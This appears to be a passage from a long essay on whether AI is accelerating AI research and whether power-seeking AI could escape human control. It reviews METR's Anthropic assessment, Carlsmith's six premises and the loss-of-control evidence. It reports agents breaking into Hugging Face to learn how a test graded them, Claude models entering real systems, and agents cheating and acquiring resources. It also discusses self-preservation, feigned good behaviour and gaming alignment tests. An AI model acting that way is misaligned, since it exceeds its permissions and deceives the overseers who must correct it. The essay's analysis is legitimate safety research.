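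Cunningham and colleagues roughly check whether the loop could already sustain itself. They use the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many AI tests into one scale. They calculate that for progress to speed up without more people or chips, each extra point would have to make AI research about 15 percent more productive. In a survey, Anthropic engineers reported that Claude had made them four times as productive, over a period in which Claude gained about 16 points. That is about 9 percent per point, and the fourfold figure is very likely too high. By this calculation the loop is not yet self-sustaining, but Cunningham and colleagues think it is getting stronger.

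The most serious objection is that researchers need computing power to test their ideas, so millions of AI researchers would be of limited use if they all had to share the same chips. Ho and Whitfill adjust for this by assuming that computing power accounts for about two-thirds of research input. Only the other third would grow in a software-driven explosion, so they divide all their estimates of the returns by three. Even the estimate for language models then falls to about 0.6, far below the threshold.

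This adjustment assumes a particular relationship between labour and computing power, which Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to measure in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* Using data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024, they estimated the elasticity of substitution from how the companies changed their mix of staff and chips as computing became cheaper relative to wages. If the elasticity is above 1, plenty of clever labour can make up for a shortage of computing power, for example by choosing experiments more carefully. If it is zero, extra labour is useless without extra computing power.

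Their simpler model gave an elasticity of 2.58, which leaves an explosion possible. The conclusion reversed when they assumed instead that researchers need experiments nearly as large as the biggest training runs, so that research takes more computing power as AI models grow. This gave an elasticity of −0.10. A negative value is impossible in the theory, but the result is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and at zero an explosion is very unlikely.

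The data cannot show which model is right. Whitfill and Wu had only 27 observations, one for each company and year, and no direct record of how much computing power went into research, so they assumed it was always one-third of the amount used for training, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024. In the second model, this means assuming that the number of large experiments never changed, and they warn that the result could be badly wrong. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that experiments took 90 percent of OpenAI's research and development computing in 2024 and final training runs only 10 percent.

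The usual reply is that experiments can be made to need less computing power. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, points to past improvements in algorithms that made both experiments and training runs more efficient. A fixed stock of chips could then support a growing number of experiments. This works if a useful experiment stays the same size. But if experiments have to keep up with the most capable models, each gain in efficiency also raises the level they have to reach, and the number of useful experiments stays the same.

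The dispute therefore depends largely on whether small experiments can predict what will work at large scale. Chan and colleagues point out that researchers can already extrapolate some results from very small models. But the transformer brings much larger gains at high levels of computing power than at low levels, so small tests could have made one of the field's best ideas look unimpressive.

A shortage of computing power could also stop the runaway process but still leave AI progress very fast. Davidson (2025), in *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?*, considers a formula that economists use for inputs that depend on each other. With one setting of this formula, even an unlimited supply of superintelligent researchers would speed up software progress only about 30-fold, so a year's progress at the old pace would take about 12 days.

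Data could run short as well. Chan and colleagues cite a projection that the supply of internet text will grow too slowly to support even the current rate of progress after 2028. Developers have partly overcome this limit in mathematics and programming, where models can learn from their own attempts. The same method suits much of AI research, because an agent can change a training program and see whether it runs faster. In biology, finding the answer may require a slow and expensive experiment.

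For this reason, Cunningham and colleagues think an acceleration in narrow abilities is more likely in the near term than a broad one. AI could improve very quickly at mathematics, programming and the design of algorithms, but slowly at work whose quality is hard to check. They also expect progress to come in spurts. If a training process has two equally expensive parts and AI makes one of them free, the total cost falls by half and then stays there until somebody improves the other part.

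Tasks that only people can do create a similar problem. If people still have to do a tenth of the tasks in AI research, and no task can substitute for another, then even infinitely fast AI can raise research output only tenfold. Tadepalli argues that the human share need not stay at a tenth. He estimates that each doubling in the length of tasks AI can complete automates about 60 percent of the work still left to people. The limit on research output would then keep rising, and the explosion could continue even if AI never did every task.

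In Tadepalli's model, an explosion requires two things to improve fast enough: the range of tasks that AI can do and the efficiency with which it does them. A wider range without more efficiency spreads the same chips over more jobs. Tadepalli drew values for the uncertain quantities 200,000 times from ranges based on published evidence, and both things improved fast enough in 49 percent of the draws. He warns that this is not the probability of an explosion. Efficiency was the weaker of the two in 80 percent of draws, so better data on it would narrow the uncertainty most. The model leaves out shortages of computing power for experiments and training, which may be the biggest obstacle.

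The last obstacle is time, since training a frontier model can take three months or more. If every generation needed a full training run, there would be a minimum time between generations, and ability could not rise to infinity in a finite time. Developers might reduce that time by improving an existing model instead of starting again, or by finding methods that reach the same ability with less training. Nobody knows how much time either approach could save. Some discoveries also have to be made in sequence, no matter how many researchers are working.

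### What a rapid explosion would leave open

Even if the loop overcame all these obstacles, people would not necessarily have lost control. The standard model describes an explosion in efficiency, and Ord prefers to call the result an "efficiency explosion" or a "labour explosion". A company could have a thousand times as many AI researchers without any of them being good at deceiving people or running a country. Ord treats the model as something of a lower bound, since these researchers could also work on making AI more intelligent. But he doubts that unlimited efficiency would be enough for tasks in which nobody can check the answer automatically.

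Luuk (2026), in *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*, argues that a system also needs knowledge and control to have a large effect on the world. He defines control as the actions a system can take, given its tools, permissions and physical access. A stupid system with authority over a dangerous machine can do far more than a brilliant one without access to anything. Gaining new knowledge about the physical world takes time, because somebody has to carry out the tests. In Luuk's simulations, an agent that always picked the best available experiment still needed about 95 times as long when the tests were physical as when they were digital.

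The simulation results mostly follow from Luuk's assumptions. He gives each test a fixed duration, so a more intelligent agent can choose better tests but cannot invent faster ones. He also accepts that his argument is much weaker in purely digital fields, where agents can work without a laboratory, as the ones that broke into Hugging Face did.

Speed still matters for control, as Wiener saw, because people need time to correct mistakes. Chan and colleagues add that people could lose the expertise to oversee AI research as they take less part in it, and that a misaligned system could deliberately corrupt its successors. The same acceleration might help people if it extended to safety research. Developers or governments could also interrupt the loop as long as people still decide whether each new system gets chips to run on. The equation has no term for the systems' goals, what they have access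 to, or whether anyone is willing to switch them off.

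## What developers and outside evaluators have measured so far

AI already does part of the work of building AI, so Good's feedback loop has begun in a weak sense. An intelligence explosion would also require that work to make AI improve faster and faster. A few companies hold nearly all the evidence on whether this is happening, and they publish only some of their figures. The things that are easiest to count, such as lines of code, are the least useful for judging how fast the models improve.

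### Code written by AI

AI's share of Anthropic's approved code rose from low single digits in January 2025 to over 80 percent in May 2026, according to company figures that Chan and colleagues cite. The company's researchers also produce about eight times as much code as they used to. This does not mean that research is eight times as fast, because research involves more than writing code, and people use more code when it is easier to produce.

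Thomas Kwa of METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that tests frontier AI models, examined what the eightfold increase in code could mean for research output. Suppose researchers used to spend half their time coding, and every result needs code and other work in fixed proportions. If coding became instant, they could spend all their time on the other work, but they would get only twice as many results and need only twice as much code. If they produced eight times as much code, at least three-quarters of it would be useless. If extra code could instead partly replace other work, and the two had equal weight, eight times as much code would mean about 2.8 times as much research.

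Kwa acknowledges that some of the code may add nothing, because people enjoy getting AI to write code. In METR (2026), the July version of the note, he guesses that a company's overall research speed would double if each researcher became about 3.5 times as productive, since progress also depends on computing power. Others at METR disagree with his conclusion.

Redwood Research, an AI safety group, guessed in 2025 that engineers would be less than twice as productive even if AI wrote 90 percent of the code, because much of the extra code would have very little value. One reader doubted this because engineers at a good company are still responsible for the quality of the code they submit. The objection is fair, but even well-written code can have little value if the experiment it was written for was hardly worth running.

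### Research tasks that agents complete

Counting finished work is more informative. Chan and colleagues also report that the share of Anthropic's research and development that AI completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1 percent in March 2026 to 26 percent in August. That is a very large increase, but its direct effect on speed is modest. If agents took over 26 percent of the work and the rest took as long as before, the same staff would finish about 1.35 times as much. At 50 percent they would finish twice as much, and at 90 percent ten times. Automation's effect could therefore be small at first and large later, even if its share of the work grew steadily.

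In September 2026 OpenAI's researchers were using 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed*. This measures how much machine work they used, some of which will have gone into failed attempts. Kahn (2026) reports in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, was worried enough about the acceleration to call for both a voluntary slowdown and mandatory safety rules.

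Google has disclosed less about its own research. Chan and colleagues quote its statement that staff use AI, to varying degrees, for nearly all coding, technical design and generation of research ideas. This describes how widely staff use AI, but not whether Google's models are improving faster.

### How much faster staff think they work

Several companies ask their staff how much AI helps them. Anthropic's February 2026 risk report relied partly on an employee survey, which covered 16 people according to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*. METR's May 2026 review found that the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk because the sample was small, the answer options were coarse and the framing was poor. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a no.

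Later answers reported much larger gains. Anthropic claimed that its Mythos model had increased productivity fourfold. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* explains that, taken literally, this means the company would be just as happy to give up AI entirely if every technical employee could instead do four hours of work in each hour, including meetings and thinking. Redwood Research considered a gain that large very unlikely.

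In its May 2026 survey of AI users, METR asked about speed and value separately, because people can be right about how much faster they work and still misjudge what that speed is worth. Someone who makes ten charts in the time that one used to take has worked ten times as fast, but has gained little if only one chart was worth making.

METR ran a randomised trial, which does not depend on people's impressions. It let software developers use AI on some tasks but not others, and found that models from early 2025 slowed experienced developers down. More recent models speed them up, according to METR's February 2026 progress report, but the trial has become unreliable for measuring by how much. Developers increasingly left out the tasks on which they expected AI to help most, because they did not want to do them unaided. METR therefore treats its estimate of the speedup as a likely lower bound.

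### The pace of Anthropic's models

The most direct evidence is in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked on it from August 12 to October 29. They studied internal data on test scores, training, staffing and AI use, and interviewed about 15 employees, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They saw scores for unreleased models but did not ask to use those models.

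Most of METR's team judged that Anthropic's models were probably improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. Such tasks have a clear goal and a result that somebody can grade. METR would not have been surprised if the true multiple were 1.3 or 3. Newspapers tended to omit that the estimate covered only well-specified tasks. AP (2026) wrote that Anthropic was developing its AI systems around twice as quickly as a year earlier, although the models may not have improved at that pace on open-ended work.

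Part of the estimate comes from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR dated each model from the day most Anthropic employees could use it, which put released and unreleased models on one timeline. Scores rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before (95 percent interval 1.5 to 2.8), or roughly two years of earlier progress per year.

The interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) explains that the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 when METR changed its assumptions about how the difficulty of test tasks is distributed, and that most of these alternatives fitted the data about equally well. An estimate of 1.1 would mean almost no acceleration. With models from all developers included, the figure was 1.4. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, or that Anthropic may tune its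 models to the tests less than other companies do. Anthropic may also have had a slow stretch before late 2025, which would exaggerate the later increase.

METR guesses that AI caused about 80 percent of the current acceleration, though other factors probably played a large role in late 2025. Anthropic's staff disagreed about the cause. One researcher credited AI, saying that people used to skip some experiments because setting up a single idea took a day or two, and that they now try far more. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor. METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training, although researchers described "signs of life".

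Outsiders cannot check much of this. Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks, on the grounds that it could help other developers speed up. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but agreed with many of its conclusions.

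METR took no payment and kept control of its methods and conclusions. But it acknowledges that criticising redactions could cost it future access, and one team member declined a job offer from Anthropic. A colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work. The published index scores alone are enough to conclude that Anthropic has probably sped up, but confidence in "about twice" depends on trusting METR's judgement of evidence that the public cannot see.

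### Anthropic's acceleration threshold

Anthropic's safety policy includes a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, describes the threshold's two conditions. Anthropic must observe or expect progress at twice the fastest rate it sustained before AI contributed much to research. The cause must also plausibly be AI's automation of research, rather than faster growth in computing power or other inputs.

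Anthropic's public risk report in August described the speed-up from AI as significant but less than twofold, according to Brinsa. The private version gave a central estimate just below two. Anthropic acknowledged in it that the true figure could plausibly be higher, but thought the estimate was more likely too high than too low. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private version. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the early-warning threshold.

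At the start of November, Anthropic wrote in the filing for its stock-market listing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, thought METR's findings showed that it already had. Anthropic's statement should not count as a second measurement supporting METR's, because the policy counts expected as well as observed progress and the statement could rest on a forecast. METR's findings may not support Cotra's reading either, because METR compared recent progress with an average over 19 months, whereas the policy requires a comparison with the fastest sustained rate. A result of two in METR's analysis could therefore be less than two under the policy.

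Cotra argues that researchers would have to become much more than twice as productive to double the pace of progress. Better models come from more training computation as well as better software. If computation used to supply 40 percent of the progress and software 60 percent, software progress would have to rise from 60 to 160, or 2.7-fold, to double the total without faster growth in computation. Cotra assumes a two- to threefold rise. Software progress depends on researchers' labour and on experiments. If these matter equally and computing power for experiments stays the same, labour has to grow by the square of the software speed-up, or four- to ninefold. Since faster progress also uses up good ideas sooner, Cotra guesses that researchers now need to be about ten times as productive.

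In informal Slack polls, Anthropic staff voted with emoji reactions and reported an average speed-up of about 12 times in their own work. Cotra finds that this matches the rough model's estimate surprisingly well. METR regarded the polls as very loose evidence. Their agreement with the model therefore adds little support for it.

### What extra computing power can explain

A company that trains its next model with ten times as much computation will usually get a better model, even if its researchers work no faster. Extra computing power can therefore look like acceleration. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd considers a one-off increase in computing power, chance, better agent skills and a feedback loop as possible explanations for Anthropic's jump in the spring of 2026.

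Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, addressed this explanation in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published on December 4, 2026. He wrote that algorithmic progress has driven most of the recent growth in capabilities. Anthropic trained most of its 2026 Claude models, including some that advanced the frontier, with fewer than 10^26 operations, the threshold in California's definition of a frontier developer. Public estimates of their training computation have typically been too high. METR was also confident that faster growth in training computation had not caused the acceleration. If Kaplan is right, Cotra's estimate should also be lower, because software already supplied most of the progress and would need to speed up by little more than a factor of two.

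The effects of better algorithms and more computation are hard to separate. Epoch AI warns that changing some statistical assumptions could alter estimates of software progress by nearly a factor of ten. Some improvements, such as the transformer, help more at large scale, so part of an apparent gain from better algorithms may come from running them on more chips.

Another possible cause is computing power, which Kaplan calls "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, points out that if AI made Anthropic's researchers more productive, the company would have had a strong incentive to give them more chips for experiments. In his model, software progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × computing power^0.45. With a fixed supply of research chips, doubling the pace would take 3.5 times as much labour. If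 the chips doubled as well, doubling the labour would be enough, but the extra labour alone would have made progress only about 1.5 times as fast.

Tadepalli concludes that AI caused less than half of the acceleration, rather than METR's 80 percent. He infers the growth in research chips from the company's incentives, so his figure is no firmer than METR's. But the cause of the acceleration matters because a software-driven explosion would have to run on a fixed stock of chips, while a speed-up that depends on buying more chips is limited by how many the company can get.

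### How to recognise a self-sustaining acceleration

A doubled pace over one year could be a one-off speed-up or the start of an explosion. The pace afterwards would distinguish the two, provided that staff and research computing power grow no faster than before. If AI made every researcher four times as productive and then got no better at research, progress would speed up at first, then drift back towards the old pace because researchers would use up the good ideas sooner. If the pace stayed at twice the old rate, AI would be adding more and more labour, but only enough to make up for harder problems. The loop would be sustaining its own acceleration only if the pace kept rising, so that each equal gain in capability took less time than the one before.

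A new method can also accelerate progress without any loop. Epoch AI found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures of AI capability. Developers had introduced reasoning models, which use a chain of thought, and this one-time change apparently caused the acceleration.

METR found that, given the newest unreleased models, a lasting change in Anthropic's trend looked more plausible than a single jump. This is some evidence against a fluke, but it does not show that the pace is still rising. Reasonable methods give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, a range too wide to detect a rise from 2 to 2.5. The tests are also getting too easy for the best models, and the cap on scores could hide further acceleration.

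A better test would track one company's capabilities over several generations of models, using tasks that are still hard, alongside its staff numbers and its computing power for experiments. Chan and colleagues want governments to require reports on many of these things, including gains in algorithmic efficiency and AI's share of research contributions. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration at Anthropic over the next year. By late 2027, the company should have much better evidence about whether its pace is still rising, but outsiders can check it only if Anthropic publishes the kind of figures it redacted this time.

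## The step from superior capability to loss of human control

Turing expected machines to take control once they could think better than people, but he never explained why they would. An AI system could surpass everyone at science, strategy and persuasion and still follow instructions. Faster progress would bring such a system sooner, but the argument that humans would lose control of it needs further premises, which the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith has set out with unusual care.

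### Carlsmith's six premises

In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Carlsmith (2021) broke the argument into six steps. He gave each step a probability, assuming all the earlier steps held, and multiplied the six probabilities.

The argument is about AI systems that outperform the best people at some tasks that bring power, such as science, hacking or military strategy. The systems must also make and carry out plans, and understand the world well enough to see what they would gain from power over people. The argument does not depend on an intelligence explosion or a single system that dominates all the others.

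| What happens by 2070 | Probability, given the steps above | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| People become able to build such systems at an affordable cost. | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build them. | 80% | 52% |
| Systems that would not seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than systems that would, but that still look attractive to use. | 40% | 21% |
| Some systems in use seek power in unintended ways and do more than $1 trillion of damage. | 65% | 14% |
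| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power. | 40% | 5.4% |
| The loss of power is an existential catastrophe. | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith loosely defines an existential catastrophe as an event that drastically reduces the value of the futures humanity could realistically have. He thinks that permanently losing power to AI systems by accident would very likely be one. He allows a small chance that the systems would create a good future, and accepts that sharing power with them might eventually be right if people chose to.

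Carlsmith requires only practical alignment, which helps explain why his 40 percent for the difficulty of alignment may look low. A fully aligned system would not seek power in unintended ways under any circumstances, while a practically aligned one only has to avoid doing so in the circumstances it actually meets. A system that would seize power only if it were put in charge of an army is practically aligned as long as nobody gives it one. Developers can therefore work on a system's abilities and surroundings as well as its goals.

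Even if alignment is hard, somebody still has to deploy a dangerous system. Carlsmith gives several reasons someone might. The system might appear safer than it is, or be so profitable that its owners overestimate their ability to control it. Some developers might also deploy it knowing the risk, which would put pressure on more careful ones to follow.

By May 2022 Carlsmith had raised his overall estimate to more than 10 percent, without giving new figures for the six steps. The first two steps look more likely now than they did in 2021, since companies sell agents that plan and do skilled work for hours. If both were certain and his other four probabilities stayed the same, the overall estimate would be about 10 percent.

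### How multiplying can mislead

Multiplying six guesses together introduces its own biases, even though it looks more rigorous than making a single guess. For example, people find it hard to imagine that the earlier steps have really happened when they estimate a later one. Suppose AI systems had already done a trillion dollars of damage by seeking power. People would then have learned that safety tests miss dangerous systems, or that companies use such systems anyway, and either lesson should make a permanent loss of human power seem more likely. Anyone who estimates the probability of that step based on what we know today will probably put it too low.

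Splitting an argument into more steps also tends to lower the final probability, because many people are reluctant to call anything 99 percent likely. Ten steps at 90 percent each multiply to only 35 percent, even if nobody seriously doubts any of them. The conclusion could also come true without all six premises, for example if researchers built a dangerous system out of curiosity, without a strong incentive. Carlsmith therefore treats his product as a lower bound and would add a percentage point or two.

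The same method can also give too high an estimate. "This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power" is one line in the table, but it requires the systems to survive whatever people do in response, avoid thwarting each other, and keep their power for good. Estimating each of these separately might give a combined probability well below 40 percent. Small errors also compound. If the correct probability for every step were nine-tenths of Carlsmith's, the total would fall by almost half.

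Carlsmith has two more reasons to suspect he is too worried. Detailed pictures of the future usually turn out wrong, often in ways nobody discussed. And most of the people he talks to about the subject, many of them friends and colleagues, already worry about it.

To check for these biases, he rewrote the argument in three steps, with probabilities of 65, 35 and 20 percent. The product was again about 5 percent, but he doubts this proves much, because he was already used to the longer version. When he used low and high guesses for the six steps, the result ranged from about 1 to 40 percent. His central estimate moved between 1 and 10 percent, depending partly on his mood.

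A number this unstable is a poor forecast, but the steps are useful for finding out where people disagree. *The Problem* (2024), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group in Berkeley, makes a similar argument with more confidence. It holds that a superintelligence would very likely have goals of its own, that these would very likely be the wrong ones, and that the expected result of building one with anything like current methods is human extinction. MIRI and Carlsmith largely agree about what AI might eventually be able to do, but they disagree about how likely it is to seek power and how well people could respond.

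### Would AI systems seek power?

An AI system could seek power without valuing it for its own sake, because more money and computing power would help with most goals and being switched off would usually make them harder to achieve. Writers on AI call this instrumental convergence, since systems with very different goals would converge on the same means. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro made the argument in *The Basic AI Drives* in 2008. Carlsmith uses it to distinguish AI from other dangerous technology. Nuclear contamination is hard to clean up, but it does not try to spread or get better at spreading when people try to contain it, as a power-seeking AI might.

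Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning, thinks this fear confuses intelligence with ambition. In *Don't Fear the Terminator* (2019), he and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador argued that people associate the two because humans happen to have both. Evolution gave our ancestors a drive to survive and to rise in the group because doing so helped them leave descendants. AI did not evolve this way, so LeCun and Zador think a machine will want to dominate people only if somebody builds that desire into it, which they see no reason to do.

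This is a good objection to films about resentful robots, but instrumental convergence does not rely on a built-in desire. The computer scientist Stuart Russell gives the example of a robot whose only goal is to fetch coffee. It cannot fetch the coffee if somebody has switched it off, so it has a reason to stay on, even though nobody gave it a survival instinct. In a public exchange with Russell in 2019, LeCun replied that this reason disappears once the coffee arrives. He added that designers would have to be very foolish to give a powerful machine an open-ended goal without safeguards.

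LeCun has a point about the coffee example, because a system with a small task and a near deadline has little to gain from taking over and much to lose by trying. The danger comes from goals so large or long-lasting that extra power keeps helping to achieve them. Companies have reasons to want systems with such goals, for instance to run a business for years.

His point about the designers is weaker because developers do not write a model's goals directly, and training can instil the wrong ones, as with the shop's chatbot. A more intelligent system would not come to see that its goal was wrong, either. Carlsmith gives the example of a program that tries to lose at chess, which would only get better at losing as it became more intelligent.

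The 2026 incidents support Russell's view more than LeCun's, though only on a small scale. *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2026) says that OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face to find out how a test was grading them. The agents gained unauthorized access because it was useful for a task, as instrumental convergence predicts. But the access was a means to a test score, and an agent that cheats to pass a test may not seek power once the test is over.

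Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who wrote a book arguing that superhuman AI would kill everyone, consider these events much more significant. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer* (Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien, 2026) cites the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel's description of swarms of agents that worked together over the summer to cheat on tasks and acquire resources and internet access. Such cooperation would make a determined attempt to take power more dangerous, but it does not show that the agents had a lasting goal that would lead them to try.

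Present models may also be fairly well behaved on the whole. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025), Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, called most current language models "pretty well aligned". He thought it would be a close call whether to trust the considered values of Claude 3 Opus, a 2024 model, or those of an average person. He was still very worried about future models. These views are consistent because the argument about power concerns systems with longer-term goals and more opportunity than any he was judging.

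### What experiments have found

Researchers have tried to test for these tendencies directly. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 19 recent studies and concluded that loss of control is "weakly plausible". The phrase describes the strength and direction of the evidence, not a probability, so it does not mean that loss of control is unlikely.

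The reviewers looked for eight properties that would help an AI system escape control. Three of them independently rated each study on whether it measured what it was supposed to, whether it covered the whole property, and whether its results would hold outside the laboratory. They settled disagreements by majority vote.

| Property | Verdict on the evidence | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Strategic deception | Weakly plausible | Seven assessments, the most for any property, but often with artificial instructions |
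| Reward hacking (earning rewards in ways the designers did not intend) | Weakly plausible | Two studies agree, but the behaviour was rare |
| Agency, persuasion, self-preservation, and goals that carry over wrongly to new situations | Weakly plausible | Few studies, narrow experiments, or both |
| Autonomous replication | Speculative | Two studies point in opposite directions |
| Situational awareness (a model's knowledge of itself and its circumstances) | Weakly implausible | The best study found evidence against it |

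None of the 19 studies gave strong grounds for expecting the same behaviour in ordinary use. In the deception experiments, for example, it is unclear whether a model was pursuing a goal or reproducing a familiar pattern that the researchers' scenario invited. The verdict on situational awareness is especially uncertain, because a model may answer questions about itself correctly from memory, and more generous scoring of the studies could change the verdict from weakly implausible to weakly plausible.

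The review probably makes the evidence look stronger than it is, because Uuk and colleagues chose studies partly for their influence, and striking demonstrations attract more attention than failures to find anything. Even so, their verdict was only "weakly plausible". On the other hand, the review covers systems available up to mid-2025, so it leaves out the agents that broke into other companies' computers in 2026.

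Uuk and colleagues add that good evidence may be impossible to get for the most dangerous properties, because a fully realistic test could itself cause the harm. This constraint is real, since OpenAI's agents showed in July that a test can affect the world outside it. Still, any theory that explains why nobody can find strong evidence for it warrants a little wariness. The review gives reason to take the power-seeking premise seriously but does not establish it.

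### Would people notice and correct faults in time?

People do not have to build a perfect system at the first attempt if they can fix its faults. Carlsmith expects misaligned systems to cause a good number of smaller accidents before an enormous one, and each could lead to product recalls, new laws or international agreements. People have held back from useful technology before. The United States built less nuclear power because of nuclear accidents, perhaps less than it should have, and no one has commercialized human cloning.

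Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists at Princeton, argue in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology* that organisations do not usually give a new system authority over something important until it has worked well on less important things. A system that misinterpreted its instructions badly enough to endanger the world would therefore fail at a less important task first, and would not be given greater authority.

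This works for a system that is merely faulty, but less well for one that has long-term goals and understands its position. Such a system might behave properly for years because misbehaving was not yet worth the risk, and its good record would then be poor evidence of what it would do with real power. Carlsmith thinks this is possible but doubts that it is the normal case. The system would have to care about the distant future, expect to gain from being in use, and deceive people who were looking for this kind of deception.

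People may also notice a fault without fixing it. Scientists first calculated the greenhouse effect in 1896 and had begun to agree about global warming by the 1980s, but countries have still not solved the problem. Carlsmith expects similar trouble with AI if the safer way of building a system costs more or gives a weaker product, a difference he calls an "alignment tax". One careless company could then undercut the careful ones even if everybody understood the danger.

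Both sides can cite the incidents of 2026. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models got into other organisations' real systems during cybersecurity tests. The testers had told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a setup mistake had connected it to the open internet. Anthropic found three of the cases by searching about 141,000 transcripts. The fourth, from January, was in a set of transcripts that the search missed and that the company found only in August, while gathering material for METR.

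Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious, so checking on this scale is possible. But the January case had gone unnoticed for about seven months. If AI improves at twice its former pace, seven months brings more than a year of progress at the old rate. A delay that does little harm with one model could matter a great deal once two or three more capable models have followed.

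Kapoor and Narayanan read the incidents more hopefully. They have long argued that AI's effects will develop continuously, without a sudden leap from harmless to catastrophic. They point out that in 2026 the public learned about rogue agents while these were still far from doing serious harm and were bad at hiding their traces. The reaction was fierce and had some effect. Cotra (2026) notes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that both OpenAI and Anthropic reported slowing some of their training to improve safety.

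This is evidence that correction can work, but people can only count the cases they find, and any agents that hid their traces well would be missing from the count. Cotra adds that there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to undermine human control. Companies publish scores on alignment tests, but it is hard to tell whether a good score reflects a well-behaved model or one that has learned in training to do well on such tests. So far, people have noticed faults mainly because something visibly went wrong, and relying on that works only while the accidents are small.

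### Could AI overpower human institutions?

An AI system that sought power, and that nobody corrected in time, would still have to overcome human opposition to take control. MIRI thinks it would succeed, because nothing suggests that AI will stop improving at the human level. Within a year, programs that play the board game Go went from never having won a match against the weakest professionals to never losing one against the best. A later program, AlphaGo Zero, surpassed every human player after three days of training, without having seen a human game. Transistors switch at least ten million times faster than neurons fire, and developers can often enlarge an AI system by connecting more chips.

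Go shows how far AI can surpass people at a task, but it is an easy case because the rules are fixed and a program can quickly play millions of games against itself. Most of politics and war has no perfect simulator. Nobody can fight millions of practice wars against the Chinese government, or find out in three days which strategies would work.

A misaligned system could also far outperform the best individuals and still, Carlsmith points out, be weaker than the best organisations with the best technology, including AI systems that do what people want. It would need chips, money and often laboratories or factories, which are slow to build and hard to hide. A plant that makes advanced chips costs billions of dollars. Other misaligned systems might also get in its way. For these reasons, he put the chance that a trillion-dollar disaster would grow into a permanent loss of human power at only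 40 percent.

In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish capability, meaning what a system can do on a task, from power, meaning its ability to change the world around it. They think people can limit AI's power while its capability grows. Power depends on adoption, which is slow. Factories took decades to benefit much from electric motors because owners first had to rearrange the buildings and the work. In fields where mistakes are dangerous, regulation and ordinary caution slow adoption further. People would therefore have decades to learn how to supervise AI, even if new models kept arriving every few months.

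Kapoor and Narayanan accept that the incidents of 2026 damaged part of this argument. They now say that they paid too little attention to risks during development and testing, were too confident that companies would take basic precautions, and underestimated how quickly AI could improve in a single field such as cybersecurity. The risks during development and testing matter most, because slow adoption offers protection only if a system has to wait for somebody to adopt it. OpenAI's agents reached Hugging Face when no outside organization had adopted them.

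Kapoor and Narayanan still reject the idea that a rogue agent is a catastrophe in itself. They would rather identify each danger and build defences against it, and they regard computer attacks as urgent because agents can carry them out without human help. They believe that known methods of control would have prevented the Hugging Face break-in, that more investment in such methods would do more good than the same amount spent on alignment, and that the law should make companies liable for what their agents do. This approach is sensible, but it depends on the defences keeping up, which Kapoor and Narayanan are only cautiously optimistic about.

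The limits look weakest in computer security. The UK AI Security Institute reported in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date* (2026) that both OpenAI models broke into its hardest simulated company network in every completed run. The network had no active defenders, and the result is evidence about the models' capability, not their intent. Such an ability could give a system access to information, money and computing power. It would not by itself give the system an army or an electricity supply, and people could still disconnect machines, though this would cause more disruption the more people depended on the machines.

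Carlsmith replies to the point about physical limits that a system might not have to defeat anyone, because it could gain much of its power peacefully by supplying goods and services that people want. If AI systems came to drive most scientific and economic growth, and most of the capable ones were misaligned, humans would be in a precarious position even if no single system ruled the world, just as chimpanzees are although no single person rules them. Physical and social limits are therefore a strong argument against a takeover within days, but a much weaker one against a takeover after people had spent years giving AI systems power.

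### Why Anthropic's risk was low in 2026

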